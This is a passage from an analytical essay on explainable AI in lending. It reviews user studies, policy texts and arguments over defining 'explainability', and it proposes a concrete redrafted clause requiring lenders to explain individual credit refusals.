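People who had only the contribution scores got 67.6% of the *answerable* questions right, so they could read the explanation reasonably well but didn't know which questions it couldn't answer. The test may exaggerate this problem a little, since people taking a test expect most questions to have an answer. The improvement also took effort. Participants spent about seven minutes with the better chatbot and asked it 12 questions on average, though the researchers required at least ten.

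In the interviews, all nine participants assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. They treated an explanation of one result as a description of the system. That assumption would have been correct for the bank's formula, but it is not necessarily correct for a neural network like the one that scored Alex.

Showing people more explanations didn't solve the problem. When Xuan and colleagues put all three on one screen, participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant later saw a ranking of the inputs by how much they mattered to the model overall, and found it "very confusing" that it differed from the ranking for Alex. Ben would be confused in the same way if the bank sent him its overall ranking along with the contribution of each input to his own result, unless somebody explained why the two differed.

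People can also find an explanation convincing when it isn't based on the output of a real model. Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations themselves, but a participant in the laboratory still remarked that the computer had used "the same sort of reasoning that I did".

In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested whether deliberately misleading descriptions of a model could increase trust in it. Their opaque model for bail decisions relied on race and gender, and they described it using readable models that closely matched its predictions but left out both factors. Experts who saw the misleading descriptions were more willing to trust the opaque model. A description of how a system works can therefore mislead people, just as an explanation of a specific result can.

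### What people ask for

Schmude and colleagues let people choose their own questions. They interviewed 24 people in Austria who knew little about AI, including job-seekers, job counsellors, pensioners and care workers. Each person considered either a program that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Participants had 30 minutes to question a researcher, then voted on whether to introduce the system.

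They asked 388 questions, and only six were about how the system would handle a specific case. Far more were about which facts it used, what it could do, how people would operate it and how often it made mistakes. Another 18 were about why anyone wanted to introduce it, which neither a formula nor an explanation of a specific result can answer. People who thought the system was risky tended to ask about those intentions, while people who saw little risk tended to ask how it worked.

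The study doesn't show that people are uninterested in having their results explained. None of the participants had received a decision, and several asked how the program would treat *them*. The researchers also handed out a list of sample questions halfway through, which prompted many of the technical questions. The study is good evidence about what people want to know before an organisation adopts a system, but weak evidence about what Anna wants to know after a refusal.

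It also shows that people are unreliable judges of their own understanding. Before asking any questions, only four of the 24 people said they didn't understand the system well. One gave a high rating based on television programmes about AI in general, not on knowledge of the particular wristband. After half an hour of answers, six people thought they understood less than before. One explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." That is arguably progress, but a bank that judged its letters by asking customers whether they felt informed would count it as a failure.

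How much people want an explanation depends on the decision. Before writing their guidance, the ICO and the Turing Institute put several scenarios to two citizens' juries in 2019. Jurors cared more about accuracy than explanation when a system diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to patients. In recruitment and criminal justice they put more weight on explanation, partly because people might want to challenge those decisions or learn from them. The juries weighed explanation against accuracy and didn't have to choose between explanations of one result and of the system.

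Professionals don't agree on what they are asking for either. *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"* (Brennen, 2020) reports on 40 interviews and two focus groups held over nine months, with 60 people in all. Its two main findings were that terminology was inconsistent and that people wanted explainable AI for distinct purposes, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. These purposes probably need different explanations.

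## Whether policy texts need one shared definition

People want explanations for different purposes, so anyone who writes a rule about explainability has to decide whose purpose it should serve. Reviews of such rules suggest that many drafters never made that decision. A rule can be clear without a shared definition of explainability if it states what someone has to explain, to whom and when. A single definition would therefore help less than it seems to, although some researchers want clear definitions shared by every law and standard.

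### What reviews of policy texts found

Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, collected government communications, reports, regulations and standards from 2018 onward in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. They sorted the documents by theme, then compared the themes with research on explainability to find gaps. They concluded that the documents often relied on "coarse notions" of explanation. Most didn't specify what explainability covers, what it is for or who should benefit. Even the term "end-users" was ambiguous, since it could mean the people who operate a system, such as the loan officer at Anna's bank, or the people who receive its explanations, such as Anna.

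Part of this criticism is now out of date. Nannini and colleagues were reading drafts of the EU's AI Act. A parliamentary committee proposed a right to an explanation in September 2022, and the governments' text left it out that November, but the Act as passed contains one. TS 6254 was also still in preparation when they wrote, and the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since settled much of what the GDPR requires.

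Newer work makes similar complaints. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about explaining and contesting decisions made with public-sector AI. They note that many policy texts don't specify whether explanations should be global or local, or whether people should get them before or after a decision. They cite a 2023 paper by Maxwell and Dumas for this point, so it isn't new evidence about the newest laws. *Transparent AI* (2025) finds that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation and most don't specify how to evaluate one. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) examined AI policies at organisations such as universities and found none that directly addressed the fact that current AI systems aren't interpretable.

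### How an undefined clause fails Anna

Suppose a law contains only the clause "The system shall be explainable", and Anna's bank buys its scoring program from a software company.

The clause's five words can reasonably be read in three ways. A developer at the company thinks "explainable" describes the program. She supplies a tool that can calculate contribution scores and thinks she has complied once it works, whether or not the bank ever runs it. An official at the financial regulator thinks the clause is about supervision. He asks for the formula, the test results and a log of past decisions, finds them in order and closes the file. Anna reads the clause as a promise that someone will tell her why the bank refused her.

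No one notices the disagreement until Anna complains, after the bank has paid the company and the official has approved the program. The bank has to choose a reply, and the options differ in cost. A leaflet on AI credit scoring has to be written only once, a description of the program has to be updated with every new version, and an explanation of a result has to be produced and checked for every refusal. Since the clause doesn't distinguish between these, the bank can send the leaflet and argue that it has complied. A competitor that writes individual letters gets no legal credit for the extra expense.

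Nannini and colleagues expect uninterested companies to choose the easiest solution in this way. They infer this partly from debates about fairness rules and don't document any cases. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental evidence. In a ten-week project, a sociology student drafted a policy on explanations each week, and a computer science student tried to comply with it, sometimes as badly as she could. One of the first drafts required a plain-language account of a medical tool's "step-by-step decision-making process". The team later judged this wording too vague, because nobody could tell which kinds of explanation would comply.

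In one of her deliberately bad attempts, the computer science student trained a sepsis prediction model on unbalanced data, which biased its predictions. She explained that the model gave a lot of weight to age in people over 50 because sepsis is more common in older people. This sounded like an explanation and was about the right system, but her colleagues sensed that something was wrong and found the bias by asking questions. Throughout the project, they could recognise a bad explanation even when they couldn't agree on a good one. Nahar and colleagues suggest that regulators might have the same ability. But a regulator who rejects the bank's leaflet on instinct still needs a rule to cite if the bank appeals.

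### Purchasing, audits and trade

Vague wording also causes trouble between companies. Suppose the bank invites bids for an "explainable" scoring program. One supplier offers a program with a good manual. Another also offers an explanation of every refusal, and charges for the computing and checking this takes. The first bid is cheaper, and the bank can't reject it for failing to meet the specification. If the bank accepts it, it may notice the difference only when an applicant asks why it refused her. It would then have to pay extra for an explanation or send her a general description of the program.

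Two auditors reporting on "explainability" can also reach opposite results for the same program. One might pass it because its documentation is complete, while the other fails it because 20 sampled refusal letters contained no reasons. If a regulator then announced that 90% of lenders had passed, the figure would mean little to anyone who didn't know what the auditors had checked.

The same principle can produce very different duties in different countries. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compares the national rules that put the principle into practice and calls them a patchwork. Some rules require companies to mark AI output, others require them to publish information, and others give people a right to request it. The details differ even between countries with the same kind of requirement. Nannini and colleagues also warn of "ethics shopping", in which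 a company defends its explanations by citing the laws or codes of whichever region suits it. For example, Anna's bank might send a short American-style list of reasons in a country whose law requires only that systems be explainable.

A shared definition would solve the problems with bids and audits more easily than the problem with trade. An American lender can leave out how much each factor counted because US law doesn't require it, and a shared definition wouldn't change the law. It would, however, make the difference in legal requirements easier to see for a company deciding how many versions of its letter to write.

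### Arguments for a single definition

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, argue that "you cannot manage (or measure) what you do not define". With a single definition, the bank could compare bids, an auditor could compare banks, and nobody could pick the least demanding interpretation. According to *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), which covers explainable AI in education, some researchers have also called for a unified framework and terminology.

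A shared definition would also make compliance easier to test. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tried to determine which explanation methods could satisfy the AI Act. It linked methods to legal duties through properties that researchers already measure, such as faithfulness and robustness, but had to infer from the Act's clauses and recitals which properties each duty demands. If lawmakers named the property and how to measure it, companies and courts would not each have to infer this themselves and perhaps reach different results.

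*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the law should clearly separate transparency, explainability and interpretability, and proposes a definition of each. It defines explainability as a system's ability to give reasons for its outputs or decisions that people, or at least experts in the field, can understand. This definition excludes the leaflet, and probably the bare formula, but the bank could still comply by giving reasons that its loan officers understand and Anna doesn't. The proposed definition of transparency has a different problem. It requires that people without a technical background be able to understand a system's internal mechanisms, which nobody can achieve for a large neural network.

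### Arguments against it

In *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data*, Ana Brian Nougrères (2023), the United Nations' independent expert on privacy, sets out several official accounts of explainability, including those of UNESCO and NIST, without settling on one definition. She concludes that the scope of explainability depends on its objective. If the aim is for people to know why someone made a decision using their data, they need the logic behind the decision as well as a list of the data. She urges countries to write explainability into their laws but leaves them to choose the objective.

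Some of the clearest duties don't depend on the word "explainability". One of her examples is a Colombian law under which a lender that rejects a loan application must, if asked, give "the objective reasons for the rejection" in writing, so a general description of how the lender assesses applications would not be enough.

Systems also differ too much for one standard to fit them all. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues mathematically that a simple explanation of a complicated model contains errors, and that reducing the errors makes the explanation more complicated. A regulator could limit both error and complexity, but as the models in a field become more varied, fewer combinations of limits suit all of them, and there may be none that do. The paper therefore criticises any rule that demands "full explainability" without specifying how much error is acceptable.

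A lawmaker could avoid that problem by allowing only models that people can read, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) analysed that choice in *Unpacking the Black Box*, using an economic model of a regulator overseeing a company. They found that limiting the company to fully transparent models is inefficient as long as the bias caused by the difference between its interests and the regulator's is small compared with the uncertainty about the facts it is trying to predict. If Anna's bank and the regulator both mostly want loans to go to people who will repay, the limit reduces accuracy and prevents little harm. This argument against the limit is weaker if the bank profits from something the regulator wants to stop.

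The most serious objection is that a definition broad enough for everybody would not specify which kind of explanation is required. If a lawmaker added the broad definition in TS 6254 to the requirement "The system shall be explainable", the bank could still choose between explaining Anna's refusal and describing the formula. A narrower definition that required the bank to explain her result would be wrong for an engineer who needs to know how the program behaves across thousands of applications.

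A policy's wording may also matter less than lawyers hope. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, had 194 graduate students, most of them with work or research experience, design explanations for a device that screens diabetics for eye disease. In a first experiment, 124 of them received one of six versions of a policy, which was either short or detailed and gave one of two purposes or none. These differences had little effect, and many participants said they had complied when they plainly hadn't.

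The other 70 knew their grade depended on complying. They met more of the requirements, but most of their explanations still didn't suit nurses or patients. Across both experiments, Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations would probably make no sense to people without expertise in machine learning. The experiments didn't test whether defining "explainability" helps, and students doing coursework have less at stake than a bank facing a fine. Still, the results suggest that a better policy text needs guidance and training alongside it.

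### An umbrella term with named parts

A compromise is to keep "explainability" as a broad heading and name the kinds of explanation under it, as TS 6254 does. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries' policies on a five-step scale, and the top step requires a comprehensive framework with provisions for different kinds of explanation, such as local and global, and for the needs of different people. The clause "The system shall be explainable" would be on the second-lowest step, for policies that mention explainability without addressing it in detail.

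Witzel and colleagues sensibly advise policymakers to start with the purpose, the audience and the risk, and only then choose the type of explanation and how much detail it needs. For high-stakes uses, they argue strongly for models that people can read from the start over opaque ones that are explained afterwards. All three work for PolyML, a company with its own machine-learning technology, and their paper presents a new technique for building explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in that recommendation.

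Naming the parts has two weaknesses. A law that required "a local or global explanation" would let the bank choose which to give, as the undefined clause did. The names can also mean different things in different texts. Schmude and colleagues' summary of the EU expert group's guidelines uses "global explainability" for an organisation's processes, design choices and reasons for using a system, rather than for how a model works. In that sense, the bank could give Anna a "global explanation" by telling her why it bought the program.

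An umbrella term is therefore harmless in a list of definitions and probably useful for organising a standard. But each duty still has to specify which kind of explanation it requires, preferably in words that readers can understand without the list.

### Rewriting the clause

The students' drafting project shows how much work this takes. After the vague early drafts, they tried requiring a "confidence" score, but the engineers couldn't tell which of several figures that meant. Asking for "industry best practices" failed too, because there was no agreed practice. A limit of three lines of 12-point type was clear but left too little room for an adequate explanation.

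The draft from the seventh week was much better. It stated a goal, named its audiences, and asked for both a guide to how the tool makes decisions and an explanation of the individual case. It also gave examples of methods without prescribing one. But it still didn't require evidence that the explanations worked, and the team never settled on one policy it would recommend widely.

A version for Anna's situation might read:

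> A lender that refuses a credit application on the basis of an AI system's output must tell the applicant, with the refusal, (a) which facts about the applicant actually led the system to that output, how much each one counted, and what the lender compared them with; and (b) at least one realistic change that would have led to approval, and the conditions under which it still would. The purpose is to let the applicant contest the refusal or decide whether to apply again. The lender must use wording it has tested with members of the public. Before sending the explanation, the lender must check it against the version of the system and the data used for that application, and keep the results for the supervisory authority.

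The word "explainable" no longer appears, so nobody has to define it. Each phrase rules out an option that the original clause left open, and each has a drawback.

| Added phrase | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| "on the basis of an AI system's output" | Avoiding the duty by having a loan officer sign the refusal | More refusals to explain, and disputes over how far the officer relied on the score |
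| "which facts… actually led the system to that output" | The leaflet, the formula on its own, and the letter about Anna's rent | A separate explanation for every refusal |
| "how much each one counted, and what the lender compared them with" | A bare list of reasons, or a "main reason" with no reference group | The bank may reveal its formula |
| "together with the refusal" | A general notice before the decision, or an answer only to those who ask | Many explanations that nobody reads |
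| "at least one realistic change" | Reasons that don't show how close the applicant was, and advice to undo the past | A search for changes that people can make |
| "to let the applicant contest… or decide" | "Your score was too low" | Very little, but a court may have to decide what counts as enough |
| "wording that it has tested" | Explanations that only the bank's staff can follow | A study of each standard letter, repeated when the letter changes |
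| "check it against the version… and the data" | Plausible reasons that a language model wrote without anyone testing them | Storing old versions, repeating runs, and perhaps giving up some opaque models |

Anna's letter could be short. It would give her score, the score she needed and the three contributions to her score compared with the average applicant. It would add that the bank would have approved her if her income had been 10,000 euros higher, provided that she missed no more payments and didn't move.

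That proviso is the condition in paragraph 1(b), and it matters even with this simple formula. Suppose Anna moves to another city for a job that pays 50,000 euros. Her score becomes 20 + 30 − 16 + 0, which is 34 again. She would be refused a second time, even though the advice about her income was correct and she followed it.

The conditions may be much harder to guess with an opaque model. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old applicant who has 4,000 dollars in her account and learns that 14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save 5,000 a year for two years. By then she will be 34, and the model may treat a 34-year-old with 14,000 dollars differently. The explanation is a correct counterfactual, but she cannot tell from it that her age may matter.

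Günther and colleagues propose attaching a card to each explanation that states which conclusions the recipient can safely draw. They built one for a model trained on German loan records. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks, with the warning that this works only if she doesn't open a checking account. They prove that a counterfactual like this is uninformative, in the sense used in their earlier work, unless it holds over some region around the suggested change or around the applicant's own details. To write the card, the bank has to test many nearby cases. Sometimes the advice will hold only within a tiny range, and the bank would then have to look for better advice or admit that the advice is fragile.

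Paragraph 3 is easy to apply to the suggested change. Somebody enters the new income, runs the same version of the program and sees whether it approves the loan. Almada (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning by Design*, argues that rules which rely on developers to build in compliance can work for well-defined problems that code can express clearly. This check is such a problem, unlike a requirement to "be explainable".

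Checking how much each fact counted is harder, because estimates for an opaque model vary from run to run. The clause needs a tolerance, such as the same fact ranking first in at least nine runs out of ten. That figure belongs in a technical standard, which experts can revise as methods change without amending the law. The EU already divides the work this way under the AI Act. European standards bodies are writing the detailed requirements, and once the EU publishes the references to those standards, a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law.

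The redraft doesn't help people who suspect that the formula itself is unlawful, as it was in the Finnish lending case. Checking the formula calls for a separate clause, which could require the lender to give the supervisory authority the full list of inputs, their weights and the test results before it first uses the system, and again whenever it changes the model. Adding this information to Anna's letter would make it longer without further explaining her refusal.
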